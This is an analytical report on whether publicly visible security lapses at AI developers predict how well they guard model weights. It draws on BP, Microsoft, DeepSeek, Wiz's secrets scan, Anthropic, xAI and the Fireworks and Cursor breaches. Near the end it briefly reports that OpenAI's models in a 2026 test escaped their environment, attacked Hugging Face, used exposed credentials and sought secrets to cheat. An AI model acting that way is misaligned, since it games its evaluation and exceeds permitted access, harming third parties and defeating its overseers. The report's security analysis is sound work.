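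The BP case is mainly a reason not to read too much into an AI developer's clean record, since a company can manage the obvious hazards and neglect the ones that could destroy it. The case is weaker evidence about companies with bad records, because the panel did not examine whether refineries with many minor injuries have more explosions. BP is also only one company, and the panel studied it because of a disaster.

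The panel's findings on culture partly support both sides of the dispute about AI developers. Each refinery had its own process safety culture. Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a very open and trusting atmosphere, which Texas City, Toledo and Whiting lacked. But the panel found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, and it blamed BP's leadership for giving plant managers wide discretion without clear expectations about process safety. Separate teams with different habits can therefore share a weakness caused by their common leadership.

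### The theft of Microsoft-hosted email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private-sector specialists, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

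When someone logs in to an email service, the login system issues a token, a digital pass that the mail server checks. A secret signing key proves that the pass is genuine, so whoever holds the key can make passes for other people's accounts. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016, and several failures made it far more useful than it should have been:

- Microsoft replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand and infrequently. It stopped doing so altogether in 2021, after a major outage linked to the process, and had no alert for keys that were too old.
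- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that told them apart, so business mailboxes also accepted the forged passes.
- Microsoft did not check whether its own system had issued a pass, and did not notice the forgeries. The State Department did, using an alert it had built on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence.
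- Microsoft lacked the records to establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It investigated 46 theories, and nine months later still did not know.

Microsoft's consumer login system was weaker than its business one. The company had automated the replacement of keys for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts. Judging Microsoft by its business system would therefore have given a better impression than judging it by its consumer system. The shared list exposed business customers to the consumer system's weakness.

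### From failures to a judgement about culture

The Board gave seven grounds for its finding on culture. They differ in how close they are to the stolen email.

| The Board's ground | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Avoidable errors let the hackers succeed | The login system that protected the email |
| A customer noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did | Monitoring of that system |
| Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked | Comparable login systems |
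| In 2021 Microsoft let a compromised laptop from a company it had bought onto its network | Staff devices, with no proven link to the stolen key |
| Microsoft left a wrong explanation of the theft uncorrected for months | Management's honesty with customers |
| Russian hackers later got into Microsoft's own email and source code | Other systems and another attacker |
| Governments and businesses depend on Microsoft | The standard it should meet |

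The Board conceded that any one of the failings "might be understandable", but it relied on their number and on the fact that some were decisions. Somebody at Microsoft decided to stop replacing keys and leave the old ones working, which is better evidence of priorities than a bug that a programmer introduced by accident. The Board advised Microsoft to consider putting off new features until its security had improved.

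The Board's comparison of Microsoft with its competitors strengthens the finding most. After hackers attacked Google and other companies in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system to record most passes when it issued them, and automated key replacement where it could. Amazon and Oracle gave each customer separate keys. The Board had asked about these systems, so it could say that the rest of the industry had dealt with the threat while Microsoft had not. In the dispute over ChatGPT's chat-history bug, nobody knew how many careful companies already had the missing check. But according to the Board's footnotes, its descriptions of the competitors' systems came from meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which had an interest in looking better than Microsoft.

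### What the investigators could see

The Board spoke to 20 organisations, including the FBI, the National Security Agency and Microsoft's main competitors. Microsoft voluntarily gave briefings and answered written questions. The Board learned through this cooperation why key replacement had stopped, which no outsider could have inferred from the email service.

Microsoft's public statements would have misled an outside observer. In September 2023 the company announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails. Soon afterwards it realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and it told the Board so in November. It did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions. People who judge AI developers from outside usually depend on such statements, for example when a company says that a lapse did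 not touch its core systems.

Even investigators with access to a company can fail to get answers. The Board never learned how the hackers got the key, and Microsoft cited legal privilege when asked how it was deciding whether to correct its announcement. The Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, despite interviews, technical reviews and a survey of refinery staff.

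### Microsoft's response

Within about three weeks of the State Department's warning, Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key, corrected the flaw that let the key open business mailboxes, and replaced its other signing keys. Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its announcement were "not material", but the Board disagreed. In its March 2024 correction, Microsoft kept its main theory that operational errors had let the key leave its protected environment and that the hackers had reached it through an engineer's account.

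Microsoft had also changed its security leadership and, in November 2023, announced the Secure Future Initiative. The Board wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee this work themselves. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, thought Microsoft was making progress and wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* calls the review "a well-earned rebuke" from a Board that had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

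### Where the comparison with AI developers is weak

BP's injury rates were a poor guide to explosions because the equipment, rules and staff that prevented falls were not the ones that kept chemicals inside the pipes. Microsoft's neglected keys, however, were part of the system that protected the stolen email. Roof falls in mines are closer to the Microsoft case, since the same supports prevent both near misses and deaths. On this evidence, a lapse at an AI developer should count for much more as a sign of how well it protects weights if it involves staff logins, model servers or weight storage than if it involves a blog.

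The Board also worked backward from a theft to the failures behind it. Almost any company would look careless after such a search, and nobody has counted the companies that kept old keys for years and lost nothing. Observers of AI developers have to make a harder inference, because they start with a lapse and must guess whether a theft will follow.

Mine accidents also differ from thefts in that nobody plans them, so years of near misses can give a fair estimate of the danger. Thieves choose their targets and try different methods until one works. A developer could have few near misses because no capable thief has tried yet, and its record would then be a poor guide to what happens when one does. AI developers also have nothing like the 171,000 reports that the law required mines to file, so nobody can repeat Yorio and Moore's test on them.

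A signing key is also much easier to steal unnoticed than a set of weights. It would fit in a text message, and Microsoft's old debugging procedures did not forbid moving crash files out of the protected environment where such keys were stored. A developer with access records as poor as Microsoft's might still notice someone copying its weights, because the file is so large.

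## Security lapses found at AI developers and what they exposed

The recorded security lapses at AI developers vary in how closely they relate to the protection of model weights. The earlier cases varied in a similar way: BP's injury rates were a poor guide to explosions, while Microsoft's neglected keys belonged to the system that protected the stolen email. The recorded lapses are not a fair sample, since outsiders look harder at some companies than at others. But they can still be sorted by what each would let an outsider do: read some files, search a database, query a model, or download one.

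### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, and its chat app topped Apple's download chart. Wiz, an Israeli cloud security company, checked which of DeepSeek's systems anyone could reach from the internet. Its researchers found about 30 public web addresses, most of them serving harmless content such as the chat page and instructions for programmers. They then tried less common ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and two of these led to a database with no password. Wiz says it found the database "within minutes".

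DeepSeek's database ran on ClickHouse, a free program that companies often use to store logs, or records of what their software does. Anyone could send it commands from a web browser. One table contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' conversations in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services.

According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, Wiz did not know whom to contact, so it sent details of the problem to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. In Satter's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak said the repair took less than an hour, and that the database was so easy to find that Wiz believed others had found it too. The quick repair could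 not undo any earlier copying, and if the database had been open since the date of its oldest entry, strangers had about three weeks to copy it.

Wiz did not report finding any weights. It warned that the open database gave outsiders full control over its contents and perhaps a way further into DeepSeek's systems. Depending on how DeepSeek had set up ClickHouse, an intruder might have been able to read passwords and other files from the machine it ran on. Wiz did not try this because its researchers limited themselves to listing what the database contained. Responsible researchers usually stop there, so their reports seldom show how close a lapse came to exposing the weights.

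Wiz also does not say whether the keys in the logs belonged to customers or to DeepSeek's own systems. A customer's key would let a stranger use DeepSeek's models at the customer's expense, while a key for one of DeepSeek's systems might give access to other machines. R1's weights were already public, so a thief would have been after DeepSeek's unpublished material.

### Flaws in DeepSeek's apps

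Security companies also examined DeepSeek's phone apps. NowSecure (2025) ran the iPhone version on real devices and found that it sent some information about the phone over the internet unencrypted, because DeepSeek had switched off an Apple safeguard that blocks unencrypted connections. The app encrypted some other data with an outdated method, using a key written into the app itself, where anyone who took the app apart could find it. NowSecure also recovered sensitive data from a cache on the phone, although an attacker would usually need physical access to the unlocked phone to do the same.

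NowSecure traced the weak encryption to a component that protected a user ID. The component's name begins with "BDAutoTrack", which suggests it came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek* also found several ByteDance components in the Android version. Part of the problem may therefore have come from third-party software, although DeepSeek was still responsible for choosing and checking it.

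SecurityScorecard listed nine types of weakness in DeepSeek's Android app, including hardcoded keys and weak encryption, and found no overtly malicious behaviour. It is hard to tell how serious each weakness was in the app, because the code samples in the appendix resemble textbook illustrations. In one of them, the secret key is the text "hardcoded_key". One weakness rated high involves database commands, but the code handles a small database on the user's own phone, not DeepSeek's servers.

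Both companies sell security services and ended their reports by inviting readers to contact them. The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) is more independent. The university's IT department itself confirmed that the Android app also lacked encryption for data in transit, and it advised staff and students to delete the app.

These flaws put users at risk, particularly on a network that an attacker controls. SecurityScorecard reported keys and passwords among the app's files but not what they gave access to, and neither study found a route to model files. The apps are better evidence of DeepSeek's priorities than of how it protects those files, because DeepSeek chose to switch off a protection for the whole app, just as Microsoft chose to stop replacing its signing keys. However, NowSecure described DeepSeek as "high profile, but not unique", and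 it did not compare the app with those of other AI developers.

### Secrets leaked by the Forbes AI 50

Wiz found the lapses at DeepSeek because it chose to look at that one company. In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* looked for a different kind of lapse across many companies. Wiz started from the Forbes AI 50, a magazine's list of leading private AI companies, and searched for their passwords and keys on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

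An ordinary scan covers the code that a company currently displays, but Wiz also searched old versions, deleted copies and the logs of automated tests. It identified staff from clues such as account names and contributions to company code, then searched their personal accounts. It also looked for types of key that newer AI services issue and many scanners do not recognise. Wiz concluded that 65 per cent of the companies had leaked secrets that it could verify.

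Press reports disagree about which companies Wiz's 65 per cent figure covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* gives it as a share of all 50 companies, as does ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, which adds that some of them did not appear to use GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* counts only companies with a presence on GitHub. The confusion comes from Wiz's own report, which refers to 50 companies in its opening but leaves "the few without a GitHub presence" out of its findings.

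Wiz's 65 per cent figure probably comes from a group of fewer than 50 companies, because neither 32 nor 33 out of 50 rounds to 65 per cent. The figure fits if Wiz left out one, two or four companies, since 32 of 49, 31 of 48 and 30 of 46 all round to 65 per cent. So probably 30 to 32 of the 50 companies had leaked a secret, or 60 to 64 per cent of the whole list.

The correction slightly raises the earlier limit on how informative a common lapse can be. If half of the listed companies protect their weights badly and 60 per cent of the full list have leaked a secret, leaks can be at most five times as common among the badly protected companies as among the others. At 65 per cent, the maximum is 3.3 times.

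The list is also only loosely relevant to weight security. It includes Anthropic, but also Glean, which makes office search software, and Crusoe, which builds data centres. It leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta. The 65 per cent figure better describes the leak rate among successful AI start-ups than among developers whose weights a government would want to steal.

### How much code a company publishes

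Wiz expected to find a leaked secret at any AI company with enough public code, and a rough calculation makes that plausible. VentureBeat reports that GitGuardian found secrets in 1.5 per cent of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. Most leaked secrets no longer work. Of the 24,008 that GitGuardian found in the configuration files of AI tools, 2,117, or about 9 per cent, were still valid. If that share applied to all commits, about 0.13 per cent would contain a working secret. A company with 1,000 public commits would then have a 73 per cent chance of having leaked at least one, and a company with 100 would have a 12 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that commits are independent and that companies are no more careful than the average GitHub user, who may be a student or a hobbyist.

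Wiz found exceptions among companies with both small and large GitHub presences. One company had no public repositories (the project folders in which GitHub stores code) and only 14 listed members, but still leaked a secret. Wiz found no leaks at another company with 60 public repositories and 28 members. It thinks this company probably manages its secrets well, and takes the result as a sign that leaks are preventable.

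The company was probably more careful than average. Wiz did not say how many commits its 60 repositories contained, but if there were 2,000, a company of average care would have had about a 7 per cent chance of leaking nothing. However, Wiz singled the company out because it had the largest presence of any without a leak, and among dozens of companies one or two may have been lucky. Keeping secrets out of code is also only one part of security, and we can't infer from it how many of the company's staff can read the model weights.

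The leaks varied widely in what they exposed. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had published keys to its own monitoring service. Some of these keys would have let a stranger list the company's members, which would help an attacker trick an employee. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had left a key to its service in a configuration file. Wiz praised both companies for fixing the leaks promptly. But almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply, and many companies had no official way to receive them.

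### A token for 1,000 private models

One of Wiz's findings came much closer to model weights than anything it reported about DeepSeek. In a deleted copy of some code, its researchers found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a company on the Forbes list. Wiz did not have permission to name the company.

A private model on Hugging Face normally consists of the weights and a few small files needed to run them. Anyone whose token allows reading those files can download them without breaking into another system. The owner might notice unusual downloads, but the platform would handle them as ordinary requests made with a valid token.

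Even so, Wiz describes the case in one sentence and does not say how valuable the models were. Most of a company's 1,000 private models are presumably experiments and variants, some of which may be light adaptations of models that anyone can download. A developer might also store its best weights on its own machines and use Hugging Face only for smaller work. Wiz does not say whether it opened any of the files, or whether anyone else had used the token.

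At the same company, Wiz found several employees' keys for Weights & Biases, a service researchers use to track training runs. Wiz says the keys leaked the training data for many private models, while ITPro refers to training details. The difference matters because the service mainly records measurements, such as how fast a model is improving, which would be far less useful to a thief than the training data. Researchers can also store model files there, but Wiz does not say whether these accounts contained any.

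### Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026

The first exposure at Anthropic involved its website. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Roy Paz of LayerX Security separately found unpublished files, according to Fortune (2026), which told Anthropic about them on 26 March. Anthropic closed access the same day. Fortune's report does not give the date the exposure began.

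Most of the nearly 3,000 files were leftovers such as logos, banners and images for old blog posts. The files also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft announcing Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described as its most capable model so far. Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake and said its own AI tools had played no part. Nolan notes that the company had boasted of automating much of its software development.

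The second exposure came five days later, on 31 March, when Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. The release included a source map, a large debugging file that programmers use to trace compressed code back to the original. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file and announced it on the social network X early that morning. VentureBeat counted 512,000 lines of exposed source code in 1,906 files.

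Anthropic told Nolan that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed and that it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. The description is accurate if a breach means a break-in, but the failure was avoidable and the second such failure with this product.

Accounts differ on how the code got out. Nolan writes that Anthropic uploaded the source code to npm, but Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the debugging file pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. If so, Anthropic made two mistakes: it put the debugging file in the package, and it left the archive open to anyone who knew its address. Anthropic's statement mentions only the packaging. An open archive would be a little more worrying than a packaging mistake,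 because developers also keep model files in cloud storage, though presumably under much stricter rules.

Anthropic could repair the release but could not retract the code, because within hours people had copied it across GitHub and some had rewritten it in other programming languages. After Anthropic sent a copyright notice, GitHub briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had meant to target far fewer. The project named in the notice was linked to Anthropic's own public project, so GitHub also took down other connected projects. Anthropic then withdrew most of the notice.

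Apple and Persona, an identity verification company, had made the same packaging mistake within the previous year, which makes it weaker evidence that Anthropic was unusually careless. But the research firm Gartner noted that standard commercial security tools catch this mistake, so Anthropic could easily have prevented it. Gartner also saw the March incidents together as a sign of a systemic problem. Anthropic released more than a dozen versions of Claude Code that month, which fits the idea that speed was part of the cause. However, this evidence comes from the product side of the company. Claude Code runs on customers' computers and sends requests to models hosted elsewhere, and neither exposure included weights or a key to them.

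### xAI's keys

xAI's two leaked keys let strangers question models that the public was not supposed to use. The first worked for at least 60 private or specially trained models, as KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2025, and some of them appeared to have learned from internal data at SpaceX and Tesla. A stranger might therefore have got at company information through the answers, without getting any weights. When GitGuardian told xAI's security team on 30 April, the team asked it to report the leak through a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later, and xAI did not comment. The second key, which Elez published on 13 July, still worked the next day, as KrebsOnSecurity reported.

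### Repair times and missing names

BitSight found that repair speed was one of the measures linked to security incidents, but repair times at these companies are hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. DeepSeek closed its database within an hour of Wiz's messages, which were hard to overlook because Wiz sent them to everyone it could find. xAI's first key stayed valid for two months after GitGuardian's first warning, but that warning went to the employee who had leaked the key, and xAI acted within hours once its security team knew. The difference reflects xAI's ability to discover its own leaks, and one employee's overlooking an email, more than how quickly its security staff work.

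DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI dominate the list partly because reporters and researchers named them. Other developers have had lapses too. OpenAI had a chat-history bug in 2023 and a Mac app that stored conversations as plain text in 2024, and in July 2026 its models broke out of a badly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Google has accidentally left internal documentation at public web addresses, according to Nolan. Wiz found secrets from about 30 companies but named only LangChain and ElevenLabs. Anthropic was on the Forbes list, but readers of the study cannot tell whether it was one of the unnamed companies.

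A ranking of developers by publicly known lapses would therefore miss most of the cases Wiz found. It would place a company with one publicized lapse below a company with a worse leak that the press never reported.

### Four kinds of lapse

The table sorts the main cases by what each lapse let an outsider do, and lists what that person would still have had to get past to copy the weights.

| Kind of lapse | Cases | What a stranger could do | What still protected the weights |
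|---|---|---|---|
| Files published by mistake | Anthropic's website files; the source code of Claude Code | Read the files | Every control, since the files gave no access to anything else |
| Open data store | DeepSeek's log database | Read or change records and look for keys among them | Whatever separated the database from the systems that hold weights |
| Key for querying a model | xAI's two keys | Put questions to private models | The model servers, which send out answers but not the weights |
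| Key for reading model files | The unnamed company's Hugging Face token | Download private models, if the token allowed reading | Nothing, for the models that the token covered |

Each of the first three kinds of lapse needs at least one more failure before anyone can take the weights. Someone who reads Claude Code's source code learns how the product works but must still find a way into Anthropic. Someone who finds a working password in a log must still use it to reach another machine that leads to the weights. Someone with a key for querying a model needs a flaw in the software that runs it. Without one, they can only collect enough answers to train an imitation, which is a different kind of theft and produces a different model.

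The fourth kind skips these steps. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a leaked key had a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to the weights at the company with well-divided systems. If the key opens the model storage directly from the internet, the thief needs only a key that still works and enough time to copy the files unnoticed. The chance then rises to 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, and at the poorly divided company it rises from 17 to 35 per cent. The well-divided company loses most of its advantage because the key bypasses its divisions.

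A developer can prevent a leaked token from opening model files by requiring more than the token for access. Anthropic says access to its model weights also requires a physical device, an approved computer and a second person's agreement. With those controls, a token found in public code would not be enough to open the files. A leaked token that does open model files is therefore evidence both that somebody was careless with a secret and that the company stored those models where one secret was enough to reach them.

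The four kinds are less distinct than the table suggests. If the machine behind DeepSeek's open database had also stored model files, and ClickHouse had been set up to read them, the database would have given access to the weights. Wiz reported no sign of this but did not check for it. Some findings fit none of the rows. The weaknesses in DeepSeek's apps put users at risk, and LangChain's keys gave access to a monitoring service. Both are evidence of how carefully a company works, but neither gave access to model files.

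Only one of the cases Wiz described belongs in the last row. Wiz gave details of just a few leaks, so there may have been others, but one in about 46 companies would be roughly 2 per cent. Such a leak may therefore be rare enough to justify a strong inference, at least about the models the token covered. But Wiz withheld the company's name, so outsiders cannot use the most informative leak in the study to judge any particular developer.

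## How model files have been taken or nearly reached, traced back to the first failure

The leaked Hugging Face token that Wiz found could open 1,000 private models, but there is no public sign that a thief used it. Another way to test whether lapses predict weight protection is to trace actual intrusions, thefts and leaks back to their first failure. That failure counts as visible from outside if someone could have found it beforehand just by looking, without breaking in. An open database would count, but an employee's plan to copy files would not.

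### The hacker in OpenAI's staff forum

In July 2024 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the incident, reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

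OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023 and informed its board. It did not announce the intrusion publicly because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and it did not tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year after the staff did, and only because people talked to a reporter.

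Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI has explained how the hacker got in. The hacker could have tricked an employee, exploited a supplier's mistake or found a password in public code, and only the last would be a visible lapse.

The hacker reached a staff forum, the kind of office tool that product and research teams share, but not the weights. This fits the argument that the two sit on separate systems. But there is no public evidence that the hacker tried to go further, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's controls stopped the intrusion or were never tested. The forum conversations might also have revealed something about the models' architecture to a weight thief.

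### A forgotten test account at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft found intruders in its corporate email, and a week later announced the intrusion. It blamed a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which also carried out the SolarWinds operation. The American and British governments link the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

According to Microsoft, the group broke in during late November 2023 by trying common passwords on many accounts until one worked. The account had no second login check and belonged to an old test environment that ran no live services. That environment contained an old test application that still had high-level permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, and the intruders used those permissions to open staff mailboxes.

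The attackers read the email of senior Microsoft executives and of people on its security and legal teams. In March 2024 Microsoft said the group had used information from the stolen emails to access some of its source code and internal systems. The company had found no evidence that Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems were compromised, and it did not report any access to model weights.

The Cyber Safety Review Board cited this intrusion among its grounds for criticising Microsoft's security culture. It is also the best documented case of attackers reaching sensitive systems through a minor one. As in the hypothetical example of a shared staff login, one connection undid the separation that the other controls should have provided.

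Outsiders could not have seen that connection, however. The application's permissions were recorded only inside Microsoft, and only someone who guessed the password would have discovered the missing login check. The attacker got in by trying thousands of logins, which a rating firm or journalist could not legally have done.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Hackers are known to have reached model weights in only one of these cases, at Fireworks AI in October 2026. Fireworks hosts models for more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor and the office software company Notion, and lets them train their own versions. Because it is a host and not a frontier developer, the breach is evidence of what can happen to model files that a company places with a supplier, but not direct evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic guards its best models.

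On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. It began warning customers the next day and published a first bulletin on 9 October. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the bulletin described access to the stored settings of customers' evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Such settings often contain passwords and keys. At that point Fireworks had found no evidence that anyone had reached models, training data or customers' queries.

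The intruders returned through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines and had a security incident on 23 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes the company's explanation that an intruder used the provider on 24 October to reach those machines and run an unauthorised program, which affected more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to 杨. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

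Fireworks reported in its updated bulletin of 9 November that, besides billing records, the intruders had reached the secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights of a few customers. "Unfinished" probably refers to snapshots from training jobs that were still running or that customers had abandoned. Many customers of such a platform adapt open-weight models, so some of these weights may have differed only slightly from files that anyone can download. Fireworks has not said whose weights they were, and the intruders may have reached the files without copying them.

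It is also unclear which breach reached the weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reports that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" were accessed in the early October breach. 杨's summary lists the same items for the two breaches together. If Bloomberg is right, misused internal credentials gave access to the weights. Otherwise, the access may have started with a failure at the cloud provider, which would not appear in any record of Fireworks's own lapses.

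The first failure is not public in either case. Fireworks has not explained how the intruders obtained its internal credentials, and it has neither named the cloud provider nor described what went wrong there. An employee may have left a key in public code, which is the kind of lapse that some people treat as a warning about weight security. The intruders may just as easily have tricked an employee or infected a laptop.

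The repairs suggest roughly what was missing. Fireworks cancelled and replaced credentials, removed permissions that accounts did not need, closed unnecessary network paths and tightened access to stored data. It also moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. A scan of Fireworks's website would not have measured any of these controls.

Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had read customers' prompts or the models' answers, which its services do not keep by default. Weaknesses in the development systems exposed model files, while the part of the product that customers use most appears to have stayed secure. Judging the company's security by that part would have been too optimistic.

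The month between the two bulletins is also a reason to treat early statements cautiously. "No evidence of access to models" was presumably an honest description of what Fireworks knew on 9 October, and 林 (2026) records in *警惕AI資安風險* that the company did not detect such access at first. Investigators from Palo Alto Networks then spent weeks on the case. Companies that make the same statement after a quick internal check and never publish an update may not have investigated as thoroughly.

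### Thieves who wanted something else

The intruders at Fireworks were probably not looking for weights. Investigators linked the early October breach to a financially motivated criminal group, and Fireworks described the attacks as part of the trade in hijacked access to AI models. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, an article for Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) listed nine platforms for AI programmers that disclosed incidents that month. By early November, Wiz had counted at least 14.

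The thieves' business depends on stolen keys. Wiz followed two, and in both cases someone tested the key within 30 minutes of obtaining it. Four days later, someone used one of them to send about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The other was used to send about 1.7 million in 13 hours, and more than a million of those succeeded. The combined usage came to over $100,000 at list prices. A criminal who can make money from a key in under a week has little reason to look for a buyer for half-trained weights.

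Nobody in this case seems to have set out to steal a model, which makes it less worrying. But criminals with ordinary aims still reached model files along the way, which suggests that a developer that hosts its weights near valuable keys may attract thieves who would never have come for the weights alone.

The 14 breaches are also weaker evidence of carelessness than they may appear. The attackers targeted companies that store many customers' keys, and Wiz found neither a flaw common to all the platforms nor enough evidence to blame a single group. Nobody has counted the platforms that attackers tried and failed to enter, so we can't tell whether the 14 were breached because they were careless or only because they were targeted.

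### From Fireworks to Cursor

Fireworks's failure spread to its customer Cursor, which published an unusually full account of how it spread. Cursor released the report on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used for sharing data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what followed once Fireworks had exposed it:

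- The intruder copied records of customers' programming sessions from the storage area, most of them from 2025. A few contained passwords and keys that nobody had removed.
- Those credentials opened some of the online office tools that Cursor uses, where the intruder found archived code, support messages and more credentials.
- On 29 October the intruder used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it.

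The intruder got onto Cursor's marketplace, but the separation between Cursor's systems kept the intruder out of what the company valued most, its production systems and its customers' code repositories.

Each step depended on a secret stored somewhere the previous step had opened. No step required a sophisticated attack, and the key's read-only access was enough. A modest lapse can become a serious one this way. But the chain began inside a supplier, so an observer who examined only Cursor's public products would have had no warning.

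### Open doors at model hosts

Security researchers have shown that a visible lapse can lead straight to model files. In December 2023, the security company Lasso Security searched public pages for Hugging Face tokens that owners had left in their code. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* reports that the company found at least 1,500 working tokens, which gave access to more than 700 business accounts. Of these, 655 also allowed their holder to change files, and Lasso said it had reached more than 10,000 private models.

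This is ten times the number of models behind the single token that Wiz later found, and nobody needed to break into anything. But Lasso sells security services, and the number of models doesn't measure their value. It named Meta's Llama 2 project as one of the organisations, and Meta was already giving those weights to the public. The finding shows that the route exists, but not that a thief has used it or that a frontier developer keeps its best models where it would work.

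Six months later, Hugging Face disclosed that someone might have gained access to secrets stored on Spaces, the part of its site where users run demonstrations of their models, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. The secrets included Hugging Face tokens, which the company cancelled. It did not publish how the intruder got in or whether anyone had used the tokens to read private models. A stolen token gives the same access as a carelessly published one, so this may have been a near miss for some customers' weights.

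### Leaks by people with permission

Neither of the two best-known weight leaks required an intrusion. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for research. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the complete files on the online forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the person, but the obvious explanation is that an approved recipient passed the files on.

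The first failure, if it was one, was Meta's decision to give copies to so many people. Meta had probably judged that wide access for researchers was worth the risk. The release policy was public, so an observer could have predicted the leak from it, and Meta's record of open databases and published keys would have added nothing to that prediction.

The other case began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Testers noticed that it resembled the models that the French developer Mistral was selling. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model that an employee of an early customer had leaked. He said Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, and had distributed it quite openly. The leaked file was a watermarked, compressed version that stored each weight less precisely.

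Mistral's own systems seem to have worked as intended. Once a customer has a copy of the model on its own machines, the developer depends on every one of the customer's employees not to leak it. A watermark only helps trace a leaked copy to its source.

The third failure of trust involved Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, a Google engineer. American prosecutors charged that from May 2022 he copied confidential documents to his personal account while building ties to technology companies in China. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one machine for training and running large models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

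The charges concerned documents about Google's computing infrastructure, not model weights. The case still matters because observers have tended to praise Google's security, and its good public record gave no warning. According to the indictment, Ding copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, about 19 months after they began, when it learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese company.

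Ding's method would work poorly for stealing weights, because a limit on outgoing data that let a couple of thousand pages through could still catch a frontier model. He had a valid login and a job that required access to what he took, so nothing an outsider might find on Google's websites is relevant to how easy the theft was.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI reported that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found secret information that could help them cheat on their test. Hugging Face did not list model weights among what the models reached, but it did not rule out that they had read customers' private files.

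The first weakness was in OpenAI's research systems, where outsiders could not see it. Visible lapses by others later gave the models more places to work from. According to Claims Journal (2026), OpenAI said that in a small number of cases its models had used credentials publicly exposed at other online services. Fortune (2026) identified a second affected company, the cloud platform Modal Labs, whose chief technology officer blamed a security gap in a customer's code rather than Modal's own systems. The owners of those credentials and that code had no part in OpenAI's test.

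### How many began with a visible lapse

Counting the two Fireworks breaches separately and leaving out Lasso's demonstration, there are nine cases. Cursor's losses belong to the Fireworks chain.

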